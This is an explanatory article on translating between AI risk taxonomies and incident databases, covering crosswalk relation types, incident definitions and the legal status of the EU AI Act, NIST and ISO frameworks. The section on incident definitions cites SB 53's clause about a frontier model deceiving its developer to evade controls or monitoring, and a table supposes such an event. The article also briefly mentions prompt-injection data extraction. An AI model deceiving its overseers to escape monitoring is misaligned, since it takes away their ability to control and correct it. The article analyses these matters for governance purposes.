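# Translating between AI risk taxonomies: what mappings lose, and how they affect incident counts and coverage claims

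## AI risk taxonomies, incident databases and the crosswalks between them

An AI risk taxonomy is a published set of categories for sorting the risks, threats, harms or incidents connected with artificial intelligence. Companies, standards bodies, security groups and universities have each written their own. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, and found that people used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. A crosswalk is a table that relates the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Each row is a link between a category in the source (the taxonomy being translated) and a category in the target (the taxonomy it is translated into).

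In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. He paid full price, and the airline refused the refund. An analyst using the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) domain taxonomy would most likely classify this incident as "False or misleading information", because the chatbot invented a rule. An analyst using the 2023 list from OWASP, a software security foundation, would probably choose "Overreliance". That edition had no separate category for false output, and the nearest one concerned people trusting a model too much. Neither choice would be a mistake, since the two categories describe different parts of the same incident.

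IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) similarly lists OWASP's "Overreliance" as related to its own "Hallucination". But MIT's taxonomy has a category called "Overreliance and unsafe use" in a different domain, so a crosswalk built by matching names would move the Air Canada case from misinformation to human-computer interaction.

### The main taxonomies

MIT's AI Risk Repository contains two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy sorts risks by how they arise, using three questions: whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each question also allows "other". The Air Canada case would be "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". The domain taxonomy sorts risks by their effects, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* currently lists seven domains, such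 as "Privacy & Security", and 24 subdomains. According to the preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the team had hoped for a single system but settled on two because broad statements about causes, such as "Diffusion of responsibility", did not map to narrower categories, such as "Noisy Training Data".

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications concerns software built on large language models, and a new edition came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories in order:

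1. Prompt injection (input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend)
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (a model with more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks the service)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
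9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical stores from which many applications retrieve text)
10. Improper output handling

OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December, which covers AI systems that act on their own. The threats it lists include tool misuse and the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges.

A top ten lists priorities, so many real incidents fall outside it. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) sorted incidents into 20 candidate categories: the ten from 2025, six new ones that the working group held back, and four narrower ones that it folded into broader categories. They also needed an "out of scope" label for cases such as a biased hiring tool.

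ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues what attackers do to AI systems. Its tactics are attackers' goals, and its techniques are ways of reaching them. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 techniques if sub-techniques are included. EC-Council, a training company, reports only the figure of 170, so correct counts for the same catalogue can differ widely. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so these numbers go out of date quickly. ATLAS has no category for the Air Canada case because it did not involve an attack.

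The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. These risks are of different kinds. "Confabulation" (confident false output) is something a model does, "Environmental Impacts" is a consequence, and "Value Chain and Component Integration" is a place where problems can start.

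IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts risks by where they originate. Bagehorn and colleagues described four groups in March 2025: input, inference, output and non-technical. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) records that the atlas had a fifth group, for agentic risks, by October 2026. IBM divides each group further into dimensions such as fairness or robustness, and lists "Hallucination" under robustness in the output group.

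A category's number is a poor way to identify it in any of these taxonomies, because numbers can change between editions. OWASP kept all ten of its categories in 2026 but reordered eight and renamed one, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Lambros and Wilson ran their analysis before the new edition appeared and kept the 2025 numbers, so their "LLM08" is vector and embedding weaknesses, while the eighth category in the published 2026 list is hidden context exposure. MIT's codes have changed too. In the preprint, 4.2 meant cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 meant fraud, but the current site swaps them. A crosswalk therefore has to state the edition of each taxonomy and give category names along with the codes, or a later reader may apply a correct link to the wrong category.

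### The incident databases

Most published counts of AI incidents draw on at least one of three public databases, which record actual incidents, whereas risk taxonomies describe what could go wrong.

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors group public reports into incidents, often with several reports per incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which relabels AIID records with MIT's two taxonomies, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Anyone who counts each report as an incident therefore overstates the number of incidents about fourfold.

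The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which clusters news reports of incidents and of hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM when the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents.

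The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is curated manually and includes controversies as well as incidents. Golpayegani and colleagues report that it contains more than 2,200 incidents and that its accompanying taxonomy of harms has nine categories and 69 subcategories.

The three databases define an incident differently, and they overlap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three for January 2016 to September 2026. They removed AIM reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, merged duplicates, and arrived at 9,001 incidents. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these. The two hold more than 3,600 entries in total, so they probably share much of their content, though the 2016 cut-off and the rules for grouping records will explain some of the gap.

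A database can also use more than one taxonomy. AIID hosts several: MIT's two, a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused it to fail. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has applied any of them across the full database. A count by category from AIID therefore covers only the incidents that somebody has labelled, and counts under two taxonomies may cover different sets of incidents.

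### What people use crosswalks for

People use crosswalks to find equivalent categories, convert incident counts and claim coverage. These uses place quite different requirements on a crosswalk.

People routinely use crosswalks to find the equivalent category in another taxonomy. For example, a company may have labelled its systems with one taxonomy when a customer or regulator asks about risks in the terms of another. Bagehorn and colleagues built IBM's mappings partly for practitioners who have already categorised their assets and do not want to start again. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page collects tables that relate its framework to other standards and guidelines, and OWASP (2026) announced its own crosswalk in September. A fairly loose link is enough for finding an equivalent category, because the user can compare the two definitions and decide whether a small difference matters for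 their system.

Mapping errors matter more when an analyst converts counts, restating the number of incidents in a source category as a number in a target category, perhaps to compare two databases or to continue a series after a taxonomy has changed. Lambros and Wilson did this on a small scale when they counted the incidents of some OWASP risks under the broader categories that had absorbed them. Nobody checks individual incidents during such a conversion, so the total includes every incident that the link between categories misplaces, and readers can't detect the error from the figure alone.

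A coverage claim is a statement that a framework, test or product addresses a given share of a taxonomy's categories. In a careful example, the MIT preprint reports that the documents it reviewed mentioned an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and that the broadest mentioned 19. Software vendors make the same kind of claim when they advertise tests for all ten OWASP risks. The share depends on how loose a match the claimant accepts and on how many categories the taxonomy has, which has nothing to do with the product.

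### Granularity and the shapes of a link

Granularity is how finely a taxonomy divides its subject. MIT's domain taxonomy has two levels, with seven domains and 24 subdomains, and Allmendinger and colleagues measured how the choice of level affects a coverage figure. For 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk in their filings with the US securities regulator, either before the incident or in the next filing after it. Using the same incidents and filings each time, they found no matching disclosure for 50% of incidents with the 24 subdomains, 42% with the seven domains, and 26% when a mention of any AI harm counted as a match.

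The paper favors the 24 subdomains because a coarser match would treat a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as disclosure of damage to the whole information ecosystem. That seems right for the paper's question. Still, a reader who saw only "26% missed" would come away with quite a different view of corporate disclosure from one who saw only "50% missed", and both would need to know the granularity to interpret the figure.

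Categories often don't match one to one, partly because taxonomies differ in granularity. The matches are usually described by the number of categories linked on each side.

| Case | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | IBM: "Hallucination" | NIST: "Confabulation" |
| One-to-many | ATT&CK before April 2026: "Defense Evasion" | ATT&CK since April 2026: "Stealth"; "Defense Impairment" |
| Many-to-one | MIT subdomains: "False or misleading information"; "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" | MIT domain: "Misinformation" |
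| Many-to-many | OWASP: prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure | MIT subdomains: compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |

ATT&CK, in the second row, is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems and the model for ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records the split of the "Defense Evasion" tactic into two, one of which is "Stealth". If an organisation had 100 incidents on file under "Defense Evasion", it couldn't tell from that total or from the crosswalk how many belong under "Stealth". Someone would have to reopen the records or estimate the proportions from a sample.

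In the many-to-one case, the analyst can add the source counts together if each incident has only one label. But *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, assigns each failure of an AI agent within its scope to one or more of OWASP's agentic categories, so a plain sum would count some failures more than once. A many-to-one crosswalk, such as the one from MIT's subdomains to its domains, also becomes one-to-many when read in reverse.

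The many-to-many row is based on a plain reading of the definitions. An attacker who uses an injected prompt to extract customer records has exploited a security vulnerability and also compromised privacy. A model that discloses confidential data may do so because of an attack, or because it memorised the data in training and repeated it to an ordinary user. Each OWASP category therefore maps to both MIT subdomains. If an analyst follows every link, some incidents will be counted in both subdomains and the converted total will exceed the number of incidents. Keeping only the "best" link for each category preserves the total but puts some incidents in the wrong subdomain.

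### Why medical coding is relevant

Medicine has far more experience of this problem. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains, gives a code to each disease, injury and cause of death, and governments use it for death certificates and health statistics. Clinical modifications (CM), such as the American ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, add the detail that hospitals need for recording diagnoses. Every few decades a new revision replaces the old one. American hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015, and the number of diagnosis codes rose from roughly 14,000 to roughly 70,000. Researchers can measure the effects of such revisions in two ways. Statistical agencies have sometimes coded the same records under both schemes (dual coding), which separates the effect of the categories from any change in people's health. And when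 a whole country changes codes on a known day, researchers can look for a jump in the monthly figures on that date, since the true number of people with most chronic illnesses does not change overnight.

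## Deciding whether two taxonomies can be translated at all

Before linking individual categories, an analyst has to check whether the two taxonomies sort the same kind of thing and cover the same events, and whether their categories have the same legal status. Matching names and definitions more carefully won't resolve a difference in any of these. Many pairs of AI taxonomies have much less in common than ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, which both sort diagnoses and which American hospitals used for the same purposes.

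### Causes, faults, harms and other kinds of category

In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture from his building site on Facebook with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him after reading it, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. AI taxonomies contain at least six kinds of category, and each would describe a different aspect of this case, which is incident 72 in the AIID.

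| Kind of category | What it describes | Incident 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why things went wrong | Perhaps too little training data for everyday Arabic |
| Attack technique | What an attacker did | None, since nobody attacked the system |
| Model fault | What the system did wrong | It translated a greeting as a threat |
| Harm | What happened to people, property or the environment | Police arrested a man over a harmless post |
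| Control | What an organisation does to prevent or limit harm | An Arabic speaker reads the original post before police act |
| Legal tier | How strictly the law treats the system | Probably not "high-risk" under the EU AI Act |

The cause is a guess, because outsiders rarely learn how a company trained its model. The legal tier is hypothetical too, since the Act dates from 2024. Its tiers depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, which here was to help people read posts.

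Two of the AIID's taxonomies illustrate the difference between classifying causes and classifying harms. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes GMF, which has labels for technical causes such as "Distributional Bias". *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduces the CSET framework, which separates tangible harms such as injury or financial loss from intangible ones.

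No CSET harm category means the same as GMF's "Generalization Failure", in which a model performs poorly on input unlike its training data. In incident 72, which involved a wrongful arrest, the obvious match is a violation of human rights. But the same failure may injure a pedestrian if it occurs in a self-driving car, and it may hurt nobody in a music recommender. Wrongful arrests also have other causes, including officers who misuse a system that works correctly. A table can therefore record at most how often the failure and each harm occur together.

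That figure is a correlation, and it depends on which systems are in the database. In symbols, P(harm | cause) is the sum, over all types of system, of P(harm | cause, system) × P(system | cause). Suppose that generalisation failures injure someone in 60% of driving incidents and 5% of all others (the numbers are invented). If driving accounts for half of the failures in a database, 32.5% of them involve an injury. If it accounts for a tenth, only 10.5% do, even though both categories are defined as before. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows 37 incidents in which the system's known goal was autonomous driving and 18 in which it was a chatbot, so a correlation taken from these labels would probably mislead anyone who applied it to mostly chatbot incidents.

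Cause labels also need evidence that harm labels don't. Pittaras and McGregor applied GMF to 41 incidents and gave each an average of 3.78 technical causes. They marked about half of all their labels as "potential" because public reports seldom contain enough technical detail. Someone who knows only that an incident ended in a wrongful arrest can't infer its technical causes. CSET's researchers had classified more than 200 incidents by harm and other dimensions, but needed a separate analysis, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, to study how the harms came about.

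Security taxonomies also differ from harm taxonomies in the causes and victims they assume. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that conventional security reporting assumes an attacker exploits a weakness and the system's operator is the victim. Reports of AI harm usually concern people outside the system who were hurt by its behaviour. The man in incident 72 was such a victim, but a security analyst would find no attacker or exploited weakness to classify.

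Many taxonomies also mix several kinds of category in one list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes catalogues that put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. The paper's taxonomy, written for the auditing company Eticas, separates risks from mechanisms and causes. A risk is an abstract harm, such as worse outcomes for a protected group. Mechanisms are the concrete ways it shows up, such as a service that people with disabilities can't use. Causes, such as unrepresentative training data, explain why it happens. An auditor needs the risk to know what to measure, the mechanism to know where to look, and the cause to know what to recommend. The paper compares this to how medicine separates diseases from symptoms and treatments.

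The distinction is sound but hard to apply consistently, even for the people who drew it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call "dataset bias" a mechanism and "unrepresentative training data" a cause, though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. They refuse to treat a discrimination risk as the exact equivalent of an ISO control that requires an impact assessment, because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing, but they still record the pair as a "close" match. Yet they record leakage of personal data as an exact match for "Prevent PII leakage", a control in the AIUC-1 standard. A company can have that control and leak data anyway, so the number of companies with the control is a poor measure of the number of leaks.

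An analyst therefore has to check what kind of thing each category describes. For instance, NIST's twelve generative AI risks include both faults and consequences, so part of the list may translate into a harm taxonomy while the rest doesn't. When two categories differ in kind, a crosswalk can still link them, but only as related categories, and analysts shouldn't use that link to convert counts.

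### Which events each definition covers

Two taxonomies that both sort harms can still cover different events, because the people who collect the records define an incident differently. They disagree mainly about near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

- **AIID.** An incident is an alleged harm or "near harm" in which an AI system played a part. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, limit near harm to cases where something outside the system prevented the damage. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't count.
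- **OECD.** An incident must have led, directly or indirectly, to harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* keeps hazards in a separate class.
- **EU AI Act.** Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident". This means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
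- **California's SB 53.** This law covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines through four situations.

Three of the situations that SB 53 makes reportable require that someone has already been harmed. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), for example, is reportable only if it results in death or injury. The fourth situation is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this clause makes an event reportable before anyone is hurt, and that New York's RAISE Act has since adopted the same definition.

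| Event | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest a man because of a mistranslation | Incident | Incident | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A robot detects its own dangerous movement and stops | Usually not an incident | Possibly a hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable |
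| A frontier model deceives its developer as described above, and nobody is hurt | Probably an "issue", meaning a harm yet to occur | Hazard | Not reportable | Critical safety incident |

The AIID's treatment of the two robots comes from Atherton and McGregor's guide. Most of the other entries are a plain reading of the definitions, and a regulator might disagree with some of them.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate EU reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that their reports may include near-miss data connected to a serious incident. Those near misses are supporting evidence and don't count as separate incidents. Mandatory Article 73 reports on high-risk systems aren't available for comparison yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the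 uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The near-miss rule can affect a sizeable share of records. An older set of CSET labels on the AI Incident Database shows 41 incidents in which harm occurred, 15 near misses, and 44 in which the labellers couldn't tell. An analyst counting only realised harm would have to drop the 15 and decide how to treat the 44.

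An analyst can repair this kind of mismatch in only one direction. Removing the near harms is enough to fit AIID records to the OECD's definition of an incident, provided the records identify them. Going the other way requires near harms that the OECD's incident class doesn't contain. Adding all of the OECD's hazards would include too much, because a hazard only has to be capable of leading to harm, while an AIID near harm is a specific event that something outside the system interrupted. Mapping categories to each other can't recover records that nobody collected, so any converted total will omit them.

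Definitions also differ on how closely AI must be involved. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object that AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre as an AI incident, although no AI application produced the smog. The AIID would probably exclude this case, because its editors ask whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Agarwal and Nene also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data fits the OECD's definition. This objection seems weaker, because the definition covers the development of AI systems and mentions intellectual property rights.

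The definition of a single incident can also differ between databases. The AIID's editors may keep one record for a coordinated deepfake campaign and another for a single notable victim within it. A database that allows only one record per campaign would have a lower count for the same events.

These differences are unlikely to disappear on their own, because the definitions serve different purposes. People who want to learn from failures have good reason to collect near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that aviation rules require investigating near misses and that banking rules use them in risk management. Legislators, however, are defining when companies must file reports, sometimes within two days, and a broad definition would make that duty much heavier.

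### Legal force, governed subject and conception of risk

Companies operating in several countries often use tables that match up the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Each row might put an article of the Act next to a NIST function and an ISO clause. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) argues that these tables make the three documents look largely interchangeable and obscure three differences between them.

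The EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 differ first in legal force. The Act is binding, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. NIST's framework is voluntary and offers no certification. ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it. The certificate shows that the organisation runs a conforming management system, but not that a particular product meets the Act. Under Article 40, conformity with certain European standards will create a legal presumption of conformity with the Act once the EU has adopted those standards. Dhiman argues that, until then, treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance is a category error that could expose a company to liability.

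The three documents also cover different things. The Act covers a particular AI system and the companies that supply or use it, NIST's framework covers the work of managing risk over a system's life, and the ISO standard covers the organisation as a whole. A company-wide policy on data quality might satisfy an ISO auditor, but Article 10 of the Act would still require suitable data governance for each high-risk system.

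Finally, the Act assigns risk tiers in advance, largely from a list of intended purposes, whereas NIST asks organisations to measure risk in context. Credit scoring is on the Act's list, so a bank's scoring system is legally high-risk even if the bank measures little remaining risk. Dhiman recommends recording both the legal tier and the measured risk. A table that merged them into a single "risk level" would lose the legal obligation, the measurement, or both.

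Dhiman's study is a conceptual analysis of documents with two worked examples, and nobody has yet validated its model in the field. The lack of validation matters mainly for the claim that a unified model reduces duplicate work, since the paper doesn't measure the saving. Anyone can check the differences in legal status against the texts.

That claim is still plausible, and it is the best argument for such tables. The Act, the NIST framework and the ISO standard all call for risk management, documentation and human oversight. Dhiman observes that without a table, separate teams tend to build separate inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports for what is often the same system. In one of the worked examples, a hospital tool that ranks medical scans for review needs only one risk assessment to cover all three documents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make a similar case for their taxonomy,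 where one entry for leakage of personal data maps to seven frameworks.

A compliance team can use a table of this kind to find evidence to reuse, but not to confirm that it has met each obligation, because the same test results may satisfy an ISO auditor and fall short of what a regulator requires. Eticas handles part of this problem by sorting the frameworks into tiers that show whether a link leads to a law or auditable standard, to voluntary guidance, or to a research taxonomy. Anyone building a crosswalk could do the same by adding a column for the tier.

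### Translating, reclassifying or sharing a scheme

Translating through a crosswalk takes the least work when both taxonomies sort the same kind of thing, cover nearly the same events and have comparable status. Sometimes it is the only option, because the analyst has a published total but not the records behind it.

When the records are available, reclassifying them is usually better than translating between taxonomies. Allmendinger and colleagues did this when they merged three incident databases. For records that no curated database covered, they used a language model to check each one against a single definition of an incident. Its instructions excluded ordinary malware and generic IT failures unless AI was part of how they worked. They also told the model to keep two records separate when in doubt, reasoning that a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate.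 This rule slightly inflates the total, but readers know the direction of the error.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies AIID reports on a larger scale. A language model rates the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm, ten from CSET's taxonomy and three new ones. MIT reports that the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That is good enough for many purposes, though experts disagree too. Neither this comparison nor reclassification can recover facts missing from the original reports, such as technical findings about the model when the source is a news story about an arrest.

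A third possibility is to agree on a common scheme before collecting the data, as the OECD proposes in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). Perset and colleagues gathered 88 candidate criteria from four sources, including the AIID and the OECD's own incident monitor. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that filled gaps. Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

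The framework avoids some of the problems above by recording different kinds of information in separate fields. For incident 72, a reporter could select "contributing factor" and "human error" for the system's role, "incident" for severity, and "human or fundamental rights" for the harm. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so an analyst could filter hazards in or out. Its weakness is that technical causes, the country and the date of first occurrence are all optional, so a report with only the mandatory fields might be useless for a time series.

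Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting now because doing so later would be costly and inefficient. They intend the framework to complement national rules, so it won't replace Article 73 or SB 53. In one sign of convergence, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents aims to align with the OECD's monitor.

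The remaining option is to label each record under several taxonomies. The AI Incident Database already does this, and its *List of taxonomies* leaves responsibility for each taxonomy to the people who contributed it. A reader can then look up the harm and the cause of incident 72 without deriving one from the other. However, each added taxonomy requires another round of labelling.

### One common taxonomy or several

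Agarwal and Nene argue for standardisation. In 2024 they compared AIID and AIAAIC against a proposed schema with 26 public fields. According to their table, the two databases shared only five of these fields, and neither had one for an incident's cause or severity. A crosswalk can't make two databases comparable if they don't record the same facts. The table overstates the gap somewhat because it leaves out AIID's optional taxonomies, one of which, GMF, records causes for the incidents it covers. The broader argument still holds, because a regulator who wants to know whether a type of failure is becoming more common needs records that everyone has sorted in the same way.

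Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also planned to merge the existing taxonomies into one, as part of defining levels of AI risk that society shouldn't accept. While working on *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they came to see the differences between taxonomies as useful information and gave up on what they call "an elusive universal taxonomy".

Their main example is hallucination. A developer may see it as a threat to the product's reputation. A company building on the model may be more concerned that it can't see the training data, and so can't reliably correct errors. For users the danger is relying on false answers, and for news organisations it is a loss of trust in public information. A single category would have to favour one group's view or become too vague to guide any of them. Raman and colleagues still acknowledge "immense benefits" in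 a standard taxonomy, particularly for comparing risk assessments. They want any standard to reflect national, cultural and organisational attitudes to risk as well as the research literature.

Their experience is good evidence that people can't easily agree on one list of risks. It is weaker evidence about incident records, because they were setting thresholds for future harm and didn't need to count anything. Sidhu and colleagues make a distinction that seems more useful for counting. They argue that conflicting definitions of an incident must eventually be reconciled, since the definitions determine legal duties, but that several taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. They also raise a problem for any permanent standard: a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under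 "other". Regular revision would prevent this but would break comparisons over time.

The two camps' positions overlap. Agarwal and Nene want every database to use the same basic fields, but their proposed taxonomy covers only critical digital infrastructure, such as telecoms and energy, because they think a general one would miss what matters there. If databases shared these fields and a definition of an incident, but each sector chose its own categories, the standardisers would have most of what they need for counting. CSET's harm framework already works in a similar way. Its users write their own detailed versions and document the changes, so that others can trace each category back to the common definitions.

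## Stating what each link claims

Two categories in the same row of a crosswalk may mean the same thing, one may contain the other, or they may be only loosely related. A user can't tell which unless the crosswalk gives a relation type for each link, and many don't. In *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) report that in their experience most mapping tables have an improvised format, often just two columns of matching terms.

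### A crosswalk with no relation types

NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* is a two-column table of this kind. It relates NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. The left column has 19 entries from the framework, and the right column lists clauses of the standard. Eleven rows contain 36 links in total, and the other eight have only a dash. The table gives no relation type, explanation, author or date.

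Some of the links can't mean equivalence. The framework's MEASURE 3 calls for ways of tracking known risks over time, and MEASURE 4 calls for feedback on how well the measurement works. NIST lists the same two clauses for both, "Analysing the results of the AI system impact assessment" and "Monitoring and review". If every link meant equivalence, MEASURE 3 and MEASURE 4 would be equivalent to each other. But a reader can't tell whether a clause fully satisfies the framework entry, contributes to it, or only deals with the same topic. A company that has done an impact assessment can use the table to decide which documents to review, but not to work out which parts of the framework it has satisfied.

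The dashes are also ambiguous. All four MANAGE entries have one, probably because a standard on assessing impacts covers little about treating risks. A dash could also mean that the mapper found only weak matches and left them out. The column heading refers to the draft standard ("DIS"), so readers should check the clause numbers against the published version.

NIST may have intended the table only for finding relevant clauses. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) call this format a "concept crosswalk". They consider it suitable for pointing readers to further information, or when few people are available to do the mapping. But they stress that its makers should document its purpose, because users have no other clue to what a link means. Their guidance covers cybersecurity and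 privacy documents. NIST sets separate conditions for listing an AI crosswalk on its site, such as accuracy about the framework and no advertising, but none requires the crosswalk to state how linked items are related. The revised crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 that NIST (2025) hosts has the same two columns.

### The five SKOS relations

The most common set of relation types comes from the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a standard for publishing vocabularies such as library subject headings. The *SKOS Reference*, published by the web standards body W3C, defines five relations for linking categories in different vocabularies. A relation is symmetric if A–B implies B–A, and transitive if A–B and B–C together imply A–C.

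| Relation | Meaning of a link from A to B | Read backwards | Transitive in SKOS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Interchangeable in a wide range of search applications | Exact match | Yes |
| Close match | Interchangeable in some search applications | Close match | No |
| Broad match | B is broader than A | Narrow match | No |
| Narrow match | B is narrower than A | Broad match | No |
| Related match | A and B are associated in some other way | Related match | No |

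"Broad match" is easy to misread because "broad" describes the target. MIT's subdomain "False or misleading information" has a broad match in the domain "Misinformation", which means the domain is the broader of the two.

SKOS also forbids marking the same pair as both an exact match and a broad, narrow or related match, so software can flag the conflict when somebody merges two crosswalks whose makers disagreed.

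W3C wrote these definitions for searching, which tolerates more error than counting does. If a search for hallucination incidents also returns some about users who trusted a model too much, the person searching can skip them, but a converted count would include them. W3C contrasts its exact match with a stricter relation from the Web Ontology Language (OWL), "equivalent class", which means that two classes have exactly the same members. An analyst would need this stricter relation to carry a count across unchanged. W3C advises against using OWL's equivalence relations between SKOS vocabularies in most cases, because they have unwanted logical consequences. Few pairs of AI risk categories would meet the OWL definition anyway.

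### Set relations and the grounds for a link

NIST IR 8477 offers a second group of relations, taken from set theory, for comparing the content of written requirements: equal, subset of, superset of, intersects with, and no relationship. These relations are also useful for incident counts if one treats each category as a set of incidents. Suppose an analyst knows that 100 incidents belong to category A and wants to know how many incidents in the same database belong to category B.

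| Relation of A to B | Nearest SKOS relation | Incidents in B if A has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Exact match | 100 |
| Subset of | Broad match | At least 100 |
| Superset of | Narrow match | At most 100 |
| Intersects with | None | Any number |
| No relationship | None | Any number |

SKOS has no relation for partial overlap, so a mapper who uses it has to choose between "close", which may be too strong, and "related", which doesn't imply that the categories share anything. The set relations can record overlap but not other kinds of connection. A model fault and the harm it often causes are related, but if their definitions have no content in common, the set relation between them is "no relationship". A crosswalk between AI taxonomies will probably need both "overlapping" and "related".

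Scarfone and colleagues also ask mappers to give the grounds for each set relation: similar wording, similar meaning, or similar results from carrying out the two requirements. Their example comes from two NIST frameworks that both require organisations to manage identities and credentials. The two requirements are almost identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". They intersect in wording, because each contains a word the other lacks. They are equal in meaning if the two words refer to the same people, but if users are only some of the individuals, the first is a subset of the second. NIST's published mapping records them as equal in meaning.

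The choice of grounds matters for AI risks too. NIST's "Confabulation" and IBM's "Hallucination" share no wording but mean nearly the same thing. Comparing results makes less sense here because risks are not actions that people carry out.

For compliance tables, NIST IR 8477 has a third group of relations, which describe how one requirement supports another. The supporting requirement can be one example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or something that must come first. If the ISO/IEC 42005 table had used these relations, a company would know, for instance, whether "Monitoring and review" is an integral part of MEASURE 3 or just one way of achieving it.

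### What to record with each link

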